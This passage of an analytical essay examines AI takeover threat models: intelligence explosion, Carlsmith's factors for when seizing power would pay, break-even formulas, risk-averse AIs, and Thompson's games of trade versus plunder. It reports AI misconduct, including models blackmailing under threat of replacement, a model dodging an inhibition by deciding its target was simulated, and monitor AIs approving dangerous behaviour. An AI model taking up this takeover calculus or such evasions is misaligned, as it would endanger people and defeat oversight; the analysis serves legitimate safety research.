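An AI with no concern for people might still spare them because somebody else cares about them. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. Christiano also suggests that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war against humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind, which might be enough because sparing people would take so few of its resources. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them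 to aliens, but he would still count those people as dead.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks it about 85% likely that, after a takeover, AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade of this kind. He gives an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough to protect people from industrial expansion, which makes the chance of both about 70%. The motive might not be enough if the AI were so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, if several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, or if the AI never acted on such a minor priority.

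After adding other causes of death, he estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. One commenter put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, partly because aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, rather than being just as happy with a trillion other contented beings.

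Greenblatt and Christiano both expect some of the deaths to come from fighting, when sparing people may require a larger sacrifice. A delay of a few days in expanding would hardly matter to a whole society of AIs, but it could decide which of two warring AIs gets most of the universe. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A fairly weak AI might also kill a great many people during the takeover because it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. In either case, sparing people could add a real risk of defeat, and the AI's expected loss would be far more than a billionth of what it wants. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

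## Whether an AI could overpower humanity

An AI with a motive to take over will still fail if it is too weak, as the factory AI was when its raid had a 5% chance of working. Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AIs could become strong enough. One system might be far better than people at things like spreading misinformation, making money and developing weapons. AIs of more ordinary ability might prevail by cooperating in huge numbers, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand over power because it is convenient, for example by letting AIs control military drones. The classic argument relies on the first way.

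### The intelligence explosion

In Bostrom's scenario, the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage by improving very fast. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a more intelligent AI should be better at designing AI. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Bales and colleagues summarize, assumes that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI slightly more intelligent than its makers could then design a more intelligent one, and so on, until some AI was far more intelligent than any person. A project that started this process a few months before its rivals might gain an enormous lead.

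Bostrom describes the process with two quantities. Optimization power, *O*, is the effort going into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, *R*, is how hard AI is to improve. The speed of improvement is

*O* / *R*.

At first people supply most of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, AI supplies most of it, so *O* grows as the AI improves. How fast the AI then improves depends on *R*. Suppose that at the crossover AI is improving at a rate that would double its ability in 18 months, and that from then on *O* is proportional to its ability. The table shows how long the next three doublings would take.

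| As AI improves, further improvement gets | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (*R* halves with each doubling) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 3.2 months |
| No easier or harder (*R* is constant) | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Harder (*R* doubles with each doubling) | 26 months | 52 months | 104 months |

Only the first row shows an explosion in the full sense, with ability growing beyond any limit in a little over two years. Bostrom gets a similar result by assuming that ability was already doubling every 18 months while people did the work. If their effort was roughly constant, *R* must have been falling.

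Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such growth assumptions lack support. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he thinks the last fifty years are evidence against them, because huge improvements in hardware brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. Bales and colleagues raise the more basic worry that if levels of intelligence can only be ranked, and not measured on a scale like length, it makes no sense to talk about a proportionate increase.

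Diminishing returns would slow an explosion but don't rule it out. In the last row of the table, effort grows only in step with each AI's ability, but a company can also run more copies. If the number of copies doubles whenever ability does, effort quadruples while the difficulty doubles, and growth returns to the steady pace of the middle row. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

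There is now some direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

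They now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their estimates for the first milestone range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Some of these forecasters have been too early before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Even at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027.

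The feedback loop that Chalmers and Bostrom described has probably started. But Grace points out that technology has long helped to improve technology, and that such loops can run at very different speeds. We can't tell from a factor of 1.7 which row of the table we are in.

### One expert or all of humanity

Grace mainly objects that an AI could outdo any individual and still be much weaker than humanity. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what generations of other people discovered, built and organized. An AI somewhat smarter than a person is therefore unlikely to invent better weapons than humanity's. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann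 among them.

She also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elephants, though smarter than gnats, do not rule them. People will also have AI tools, so an AI would have to overpower humans equipped with the best of those tools.

Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, and forecasting the weather much further ahead may be impossible at any level of intelligence. Such limits offer less protection in a conflict, because an AI only has to be better than its opponents to win, and Grace accepts that competitive tasks probably leave plenty of room for that.

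Copying is a bigger problem for Grace's argument. If a company ran a million copies of an AI that matched a top expert, it would have ten times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and no single copy would need to be a super-genius. Grace thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But she adds that the danger depends on how much of this labor goes into seizing power rather than into ordinary work, such as doing their owners' accounts.

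Defenders of the classic argument also reply that it doesn't matter if the first superhuman AIs are too weak to overpower humanity. Developers will keep building stronger ones, because people want things that are hard to get, and competition makes those things harder to get. For example, a political party whose election rival has a very good AI will want a better one. Some level of capability must be enough to overpower humanity, so defenders conclude that AI will reach it sooner or later unless progress stops.

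This argument is convincing if the rest of the world doesn't change. Some AI could surely have overpowered the humanity of 2022, but the capability needed rises as defenses improve, and people can use AI to improve them. One critic compares AIs to soldiers. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 men, and far fewer modern soldiers could probably have done it. Weapons have made each soldier much more powerful over the centuries, yet no single soldier today can conquer even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too.

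The level could also fall if people automate more factories, power grids and weapons, because an AI would then need less strength to run the world without humans. Since the level can change, whether AI ever reaches it depends on how fast each side improves, which is why the intelligence explosion matters so much to the argument. Suppose it takes two years to secure the world's important computer systems against today's AIs. The finished defenses will face AIs about 2.5 times as capable as the ones they were designed for if AI's ability doubles every 18 months, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every three months.

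### One AI or many

The capability premise is true if an AI could prevail "alone or together with others". This covers several quite different situations, which Carlsmith separates in a 2025 essay.

He first distinguishes takeovers by their chance of success. A takeover is easy if an attempt would very probably work, and non-easy if the chance is smaller but still significant. The word "could" covers both cases, but the difference matters because a serious risk of failure can deter an AI, as it deterred the factory AI from raiding the mines.

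The second distinction is how many AIs a takeover requires. Carlsmith counts each running copy of a model as a separate AI, so a million copies acting together are many AIs, though if one copy escapes and then multiplies, he is inclined to call that a takeover by a single AI. When a takeover requires several AIs, they might coordinate, as when an AI assigned to monitor another approves behavior it knows is dangerous. They might also act independently. For example, one company's best model might go rogue, and when people turn to a second company's model for help, it might go rogue too, for separate reasons.

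Someone who relies on one of these scenarios has to defend claims that the others don't need.

| Kind of takeover | What the AIs must be able to do | What else needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| By one AI, easily | One AI would very probably win if it tried | How it got so far ahead of people and of other AIs |
| By one AI, but not easily | One AI has a significant chance of winning | Why it would accept the risk of failure |
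| By several AIs, coordinating | The group could win, even if no member could win alone | Why all of them are misaligned, how they manage to coordinate, and why they prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people |
| By several AIs, independently | People would lose control if all of them stopped obeying | Why all of them are misaligned, and why they go rogue so close together that people can't correct one failure before the next |

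The last row is easier to satisfy than it can look. If three AIs each have a 10% chance of going rogue in a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three do so in the same year is only 0.1%. But a war or some other breakdown of order could tempt all of them at once. If it raised each chance to 80%, the chance of all three going rogue would be about 51%. One AI's rebellion might also persuade the others that this is their best opportunity.

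The classic story belongs in the first row. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be in that position if progress is extremely fast, but he doesn't think it obvious. By the time it arrives, slightly weaker AIs will already be everywhere, and its developers will probably have used some of them to tighten security and to watch it. It is also unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over a great many fast copies of an AI only somewhat smarter than people.

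This defense relies on other powerful AIs, which might join the one they are supposed to restrain or independently stop obeying people. The constraint premise addresses whether they would. Carlsmith therefore thinks that a broader condition, global vulnerability, will be much harder to avoid. Humanity is globally vulnerable when its control of the future depends on AIs not choosing to seize power, on people's active efforts to restrict what AIs can do, or on both. For example, a company relies on restriction if it keeps its AI behind strong security, and on the AI's motives if it knows the AI could break out but trusts it not to.

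Carlsmith thinks that AI development is on course for global vulnerability of some kind. This is the easiest version of the capability premise to believe, since it doesn't require one AI to be stronger than everyone else. But it gives the argument for catastrophe weaker support, because vulnerable people may come to no harm if the restrictions hold or if the AIs were never going to attack. Carlsmith compares this to doing an experiment near a supervolcano, where an eruption must be avoided but may not have been about to happen. An argument from this weaker version therefore depends more on the pursuit, incentive and constraint premises.

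### From one network to a civilization

Hacking is the part of a possible takeover with the most recent evidence. In April 2026 a Claude model became the first AI to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

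The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions might not do the same. No security team was monitoring or defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test that uses real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

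Even with these caveats, the results are strong evidence that AI can break into a well-secured network on its own. They undermine any argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous because it needs an expert to guide it. An attacker that can break into one network for $50 can also afford to try thousands.

But a takeover would require much more than breaking in. People who discover an intruder can disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police, and the AI would have to survive all of this on many networks at once. It would also need electricity, working hardware and eventually new chips, so it would have to control power stations and factories or the people who run them. A simulated company network contains none of these things. The test also measured only attack, though defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Constantin (2026) reported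 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. A test in which AIs defended the network as well as attacking it would give better evidence of which side is gaining.

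## How an AI would weigh a takeover against cooperation

An AI that could break into thousands of networks might still do better by leaving them alone. The incentive premise is that when an AI stands to gain control of the world, attacking would serve it better than cooperating.

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that convergent subgoals are less threatening than they look when an AI could plausibly beat humanity but couldn't count on it. Such an AI has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. A lower chance of success therefore also gives the AI less reason to attack.

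A weaker AI is less likely to win if it attempts a takeover and may also be less willing to try, and these effects multiply. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about an AI's goals and thinks the minimum chance of success it would require before attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the AI's real chance is 80%, there is an 80% probability that it tries and an 80% probability that it wins if it tries, so the risk of a takeover is 64%. If its real chance is 40%, the risk is only 16%. The even spread is an assumption made for illustration, but the risk will fall faster than the AI's chance of success whenever weaker AIs are less willing to try.

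### Carlsmith's four factors

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares the AI's best way of seizing power with the best thing it could do instead. Besides the chance of success, he thinks the choice depends on four things, each paired with an attitude of the AI's:

- The payoff is the power the AI would have after succeeding, and the state of the world it would then be in. How much the AI values this is its ambition.
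- The path is what the AI would have to do to get there, such as lying or killing. Its reluctance to do these things is its inhibition.
- Failure covers the outcomes in which the AI tries and loses. How much it wants to avoid them is its failure aversion.
- The best cooperative option is whatever the AI could get without seizing power. How much it likes this is its satisfaction.

His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants money that she can spend only in hiding, how much she minds stealing, how much she fears the police, and how happy she is in her job.

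Carlsmith's 2021 report didn't lay the choice out like this, and he now thinks it left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. When he published an earlier version of the framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), a commenter said that critics had been making this point for years. Carlsmith replied that he agreed the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the report's weakest parts. He also pointed out that he had discussed incentives in the report, where he wrote that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

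### The break-even chance

The factory AI's choice about the zinc mines was a simple case, in which failure was worth nothing and the AI had no qualms about raiding. To cover the other factors, write *S* for the value of success, *F* for the value of failure, *C* for the value of the best cooperative option and *p* for the chance of success. Let *K* be the cost, to the AI, of doing things it is reluctant to do. For simplicity, assume that it bears this cost whether or not it wins, since an AI that lies and then loses has still lied. Trying to take over pays only if

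*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *K* > *C*,

which, when success is better than failure, means that

*p* > (*C* + *K* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The table gives the break-even chance for some made-up values. Success is worth 100 in every row.

| The AI's situation | *F* | *C* | *K* | Takeover pays only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal, no inhibitions | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Satiable goal that cooperation nearly fulfils | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
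| Open-ended goal, some inhibitions | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Open-ended goal, strong inhibitions | 0 | 40 | 70 | Never |
| Open-ended goal, strong aversion to failure | −100 | 40 | 0 | 70% |
| People are about to replace the AI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2% |

The last row is the most worrying, because an AI with almost nothing to lose will gamble on a very small chance of success. The models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments were in roughly this position, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that misaligned AIs generally are too, as things currently stand. If an AI that wanted paperclips openly started making them, people would soon modify it or shut it down, so good behavior gets it very few paperclips. An AI that is only partly misaligned has more to lose if it also likes being helpful, because its ordinary work already gives it some of what it wants.

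The value of cooperating also includes whatever the AI could seize later. Suppose an AI in the first row has a 30% chance of success today, expects a 90% chance next year, and thinks there is a 20% chance that people will retrain it before then. Attacking now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, so it waits. While it waits, it will look just like an AI that has decided to cooperate permanently, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

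### Attitudes to risk

The numbers in the table measure how much an AI values each outcome, not how many resources it would have. Suppose cooperating would bring an AI 1% of the resources that a takeover would. If it values every extra unit as much as the last, cooperation is worth 1 and the AI will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 1%. If value grows only with the square root of resources, cooperation is worth 10 and the break-even chance is 10%. Economists call the second AI risk-averse, because it would prefer a smaller amount for certain to a gamble that yields more on average. A satiable goal is an extreme case of this.

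In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a limit. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many copies, the AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If the copies would just fill the universe, it will take the gamble. An AI with a far higher limit might be cautious again, because it might care mainly about the tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources, and owning a thousand times as much of the universe wouldn't make its physics research a thousand times better. Salamon suggests that many AIs would therefore be less greedy for resources than one might expect. This is speculative, but it shows that an AI with an open-ended goal won't always prefer to gamble.

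Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 language models and found that their attitudes to risk were stable but differed widely between models. Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it more cautious. This is mildly encouraging, though a model's caution in an economic exercise may not carry over to a choice about its own future.

### When takeover is easy

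The classic argument seldom goes into any of this, and Carlsmith thinks he can explain why. It assumes that a superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage. He imagines a slightly stronger version, in which the AI could take over very easily and in a great many ways. Its chance of success is then close to 100%, so how much it dislikes failure no longer matters. If it objects to one method, it can choose another, so *K* is close to zero. All that remains of the formula is

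*S* > *C*,

and any gain from taking over, however slight, is enough.

Bostrom's AI could have reason to take over the world just to recount its paperclips and be surer that it had met its goal. But if the AI is already 99.99% sure that it has made its only paperclip, a takeover can add at most 0.01 percentage points to its confidence. Carlsmith points out that a takeover would look much less appealing if the attempt carried a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy that paperclip.

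He also doubts that an easy takeover would always be an improvement for the AI. Someone might like to be given a peaceful kingdom, but not want it if taking it would reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. Or suppose you care about making one paperclip and about spending the next week with your family. If conquering the world means a month away from home, you might reasonably stay and accept a slightly lower chance of making the paperclip. A defender can reply that the AI would be powerful enough to take the kingdom intact, or to conquer the world without leaving home, but each reply requires a stronger premise about the AI's capabilities.

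Carlsmith says he knows of no very clean argument that AIs would try to take over if they couldn't do it so easily. He sees difficulties in controlling their goals, abilities and circumstances, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This is a large concession, because the first AIs people build will probably be too weak to take over that easily.

### Getting round an inhibition

The more paths to takeover a powerful AI has, the more likely it is that there is at least one it doesn't object to. Suppose there are ten, and the AI's inhibitions have a 90% chance of ruling out each one, independently of the others. The chance that they rule out all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Researchers call the possibility that some path stays open the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. For example, an AI with a strict rule against killing might have no rule against designing another AI that kills.

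Carlsmith suspects the problem may not be so hard in practice if developers have good control over what an AI objects to. They could give it rules against lying, manipulation and hacking, against doing anything people would disapprove of at the time, and against taking over at all. A rule against taking over applies to all ten paths. If it has a 90% chance of working, the chance that some path stays open is at most 10%, compared with 65% for the separate rules. If an AI has only a few ways to take over, even rough training against obvious misconduct might block them.

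An AI with an inhibition against takeover might still evade it by reading the evidence to suit itself and deciding that what it is doing isn't really a takeover. Claude Mythos 5 had something like an inhibition against attacking the real PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, but it got round this by deciding that its target was probably simulated.

Developers also can't make every inhibition as broad as possible, because an AI that runs a company has to compete for customers and money, so it can't object to every kind of power-seeking. A fixed reluctance also matters less as the value of success grows. In the third row of the table, if success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even chance would fall from 60% to 6%.

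### Whether an easy takeover would be worth it

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who worries less than most about AI takeover, commented that the 2024 essay had missed his main reason for being less worried. He argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labor, get rich lawfully and buy a huge number of them. To take over violently, it would have to spend resources on a war against people and against other AIs that didn't want it to win, and it could lose everything. He added that he doesn't share the values of nearly anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him.

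Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, replied that Barnett was really denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett disagreed, writing that a takeover "can be both possible and easy without being rational", because the AI might calculate that it would end up one paperclip worse off. He also argued that conquest's advantage over compromise can shrink as conquest gets easier, presumably because an AI strong enough to win easily could also earn a lot.

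Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed, and would be worth 100 if it broke nothing, while trade is worth 90. If the fighting destroys 5, the AI does better by attacking. If the fighting destroys 15, it does better by trading, even though it was sure to win. So Barnett is right that certain victory isn't enough. But Kokotajlo counts the costs of fighting as part of how easy a takeover is, and if those costs are really close to zero, an AI with an open-ended goal will nearly always gain by taking what others hold. (How much trade with people could be worth to such an AI is a large question of its own.)

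Barnett's point about his own safety is weaker. The people around him are about as strong as he is and live under the same laws, so most of them could expect to lose more than they gained by attacking him. His safety among them is therefore little evidence of how an AI with an enormous advantage would act.

Kokotajlo also objected to the focus on violence. He suggested that AIs might spread an ideology so compelling that people would submit to them voluntarily. Or they might bribe politicians to legalize the heat from self-copying factories on the ocean floor, and then boil the oceans with it. Barnett regarded the factories as violent and unlawful, but he conceded that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful, lawful handover of power.

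This is a serious gap, because an AI may lose very little if a peaceful takeover attempt fails. Suppose cooperation is worth 40 and an AI whose lobbying fails is left with 38. If it has no inhibitions about lobbying, a chance of success of only about 3% makes the attempt worthwhile. The risk of failure therefore deters a war much more than it deters a long series of small, legal steps.

### Making cooperation worth more

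Under this formula, people could keep an AI from attacking by lowering its chance of success, strengthening its inhibitions, reducing what it would gain by winning, or improving what it gets by cooperating. They could also make failure worse for it, but Carlsmith urges great caution about that, on both ethical and practical grounds. Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression.

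The most detailed recent proposal is Forethought's, which is to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources and then pay them. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it trusted them completely. But suppose it values *w* dollars at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

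This can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of the whole universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their word, an offer of *x* dollars is enough when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

which works out at about $394. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI with a far weaker aversion to risk would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a company could still afford if the AI's work were valuable enough. Too much caution would cause a different problem, because the AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning more with a lower probability.

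The scheme works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it is 99% sure of winning and 98% sure of being paid, no offer is large enough. Forethought therefore hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, paying them to admit any misalignment and help align their successors. An AI might also not believe such promises, though Salamon notes that small promises people can keep quickly are easier to trust.

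A cautious AI might also wait until a takeover was nearly sure to succeed, whereas a reckless one would try early and get caught, which would at least warn everyone. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors replied that the work people could buy from cautious AIs would reduce the danger much more than catching reckless ones would, without the risk that a reckless one succeeds. That seems right if the AIs do honest work in return for payment, but much less so if they take the money and wait for a chance to take over.

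Developers can't rehearse a real takeover, so they would have to train an AI on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option in 2% of the high-stakes questions. Training on low stakes raised this to about 70% with the best methods, and the effect held at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Other small models gave similar results. The effect is surprisingly large, but a safeguard that fails three times in ten is unreliable, and the models were only answering questions about gambles.

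## Why trade might pay an AI that does not care about people

An AI that does not care about people will still trade with them if it gains more from trading than from attacking. The incentive premise therefore depends partly on what people have to sell and how long an AI that is better than them at everything would want to buy it. Some economists and legal scholars think that could be a very long time.

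### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 how someone can gain by buying from people who are worse at making everything, according to Econlib. The gain depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to make another. The side that gives up less has what economists call a comparative advantage in making that other thing.

Suppose that in an hour the factory AI can make 10 tonnes of wire or refine 4 tonnes of zinc, while a team of workers can make 1 tonne of wire or refine 2 tonnes of zinc. The AI is better at both. But it gives up 2.5 tonnes of wire for each tonne of zinc it refines, while the workers give up only half a tonne. Both sides are therefore better off if the AI makes wire and trades the workers between 0.5 and 2.5 tonnes of it for each tonne of zinc.

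Suppose the AI needs 20 tonnes of zinc and can trade 1 tonne of wire for each tonne. It would need 5 hours to refine that much zinc but only 2 to make 20 tonnes of wire, so trading saves it 3 hours, enough to make another 30 tonnes of wire. The workers spend 10 hours refining the zinc and get 20 tonnes of wire, twice what they could have made in that time.

An AI that outdoes people at every task can gain from trading with them only because its time is limited. It can copy itself, but the copies need chips to run on. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that a shortage of computing power could therefore keep people in well-paid work. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. Giving the human the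 medical appointment still makes sense, because the computing power produces more value in engineering.

Smith himself points out an exception. People don't need chips, but both people and AI need energy. If more energy were enough to produce more computing power, starving people to run more AI might be profitable. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, the land and effort that went into keeping horses had more profitable uses.

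Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, since chip factories are very expensive and getting more so. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had only said the good outcome was possible, and he favored limits on the land and energy that data centers can use. Such limits would help, but an AI that had overpowered the government could ignore them.

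The wire example shows how easily the exception could apply. Trade saves the AI 3 hours. If the energy that keeps the workers alive and working could run the AI for more than 3 extra hours, it would do better to take the energy and refine its own zinc. If the AI becomes 100 times better at both tasks, trade still gains it 30 tonnes of wire, but it can now make that much in under two minutes. It would then do better to cut the workers off even if their energy could run it for only two minutes. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but that gain may be smaller than what the AI could get by taking the resources that keep the other side alive.

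### Thompson's four games

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants paperclips, and people own the zinc. He analyzes four games, each putting people in a weaker position than the one before.

| Situation | The AI's choices | People's choices | The AI's payoffs, best first | People's payoffs, best first |
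|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Trade or steal | Punish theft or let it go | Unpunished theft; trade; punished theft | Trade; then punishing or letting it go, whichever costs less |
| People can flee to a rival AI | Trade, skim or plunder, every round | Stay, flee or try to punish | Plunder; skimming; what remains after people flee; trade | Trade; losing a little; fleeing; staying and losing everything |
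| People can't flee | Trade, tax or plunder, every round | None | Plunder; tax; plundering people who have little left; trade | Trade; paying the tax; losing everything |
| The AI has one chance | Trade, steal or ignore people | Make a surplus or only what they need | Stealing a surplus; trade; ignoring people; stealing when there is no surplus | Trade; keeping a surplus; keeping the little they make; losing that little; losing a surplus |

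When people can punish theft, the AI moves first and has to predict their response. The threat of punishment deters it only if people would want to carry it out after a theft. Suppose trading for zinc is worth 40 to the AI, stealing it unpunished is worth 100, and stealing it and being punished is worth −50. Suppose also that people would lose 80 if they did nothing about the theft. If they would lose only 30 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do so, and the AI trades. If they would lose 90, they will do nothing, and the AI steals.

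Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals that control neighboring areas. The game now goes on indefinitely. If the AI ever plunders people, they move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never bring it back. The AI won't trade, since it can take zinc without paying, but if it is patient enough, it will take only a modest share so that people have a reason to stay. Thompson assumes that the rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. If every AI plundered, or they all agreed not to compete, moving would not help people.

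The third AI has no rivals, and people have no moves in this game, so they cannot escape. But the AI still loses something by plundering them, because people who have lost everything make less zinc afterwards. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler gains from what his subjects will produce and so has reason not to ruin them.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by plundering, *T* what it gets each round by taxing, and *s* what it gets in each later round if it has plundered. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure its patience, so that if δ is 0.8, a tonne of zinc next round is worth as much to it as 0.8 tonnes now. Taxing forever is worth

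*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ),

and plundering is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 5, δ has to be at least 70/95, or about 0.74, for the AI to tax rather than plunder. An AI with a δ of 0.8 values taxing at 150 and plundering at 120, so it taxes. At 0.6 the figures are 75 and 107.5, so it plunders. The same condition determines whether the AI with rivals will skim, where *T* is the amount it skims and *s* is what it gets after people leave.

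Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because software has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, and that the AI would feed and educate its slaves as far as that raised their output. People would survive in that case, but the prospect is not reassuring.

The last AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in keeping people productive. This time people move first. If they pile up zinc, the AI steals it. If they make only what they need, there is hardly anything to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay them in advance to make more. Suppose trade is worth 40 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 20. If it pays in advance, it has to wait for the zinc, so the trade is worth only β × 40, where β measures its patience over that wait. It will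 pay if β is at least 20/40, or 0.5. People can work this out, so they make no surplus until it pays. Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

He calls this the bleakest case, though people get the full price of their zinc if the AI is patient enough to pay. This result depends on people being free to stop working. An AI that could steal whatever it liked could presumably also threaten to kill anyone who didn't produce, but the game doesn't include that option.

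Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, although other researchers have suggested it as a way to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown.

The warning makes sense for an AI that already dominates everyone. But a short-sighted AI has less reason to spend years becoming dominant. The warning also doesn't apply to agents like those of Cullen and colleagues, which showed no preference about how long a game lasted but still made good use of the time they had.

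### When replacing people pays better

Patience in Thompson's formula depends on how fast the AI can grow its resources, as well as on its temperament. Suppose the AI can invest what it takes, so that a tonne of zinc now becomes two tonnes by the next round. A tonne that arrives next round is then worth only half as much to it as a tonne today. Its δ is 0.5 and it plunders, even if it would be willing to wait a million years for its paperclips. An AI that is growing very rapidly could be in this position.

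A bigger problem is that the AI in these games never replaces people. After it plunders them, it still relies on them for zinc, so its income falls from 100 to 5. Suppose it puts its own machines in the mines, and they bring in 20 a round. With 20 in place of *s*, δ has to be at least 70/80, or about 0.88, for taxing people to pay as well as plundering them. If the machines bring in 30 or more, no amount of patience is enough, because they earn at least as much as the tax did and the AI also keeps the plunder.

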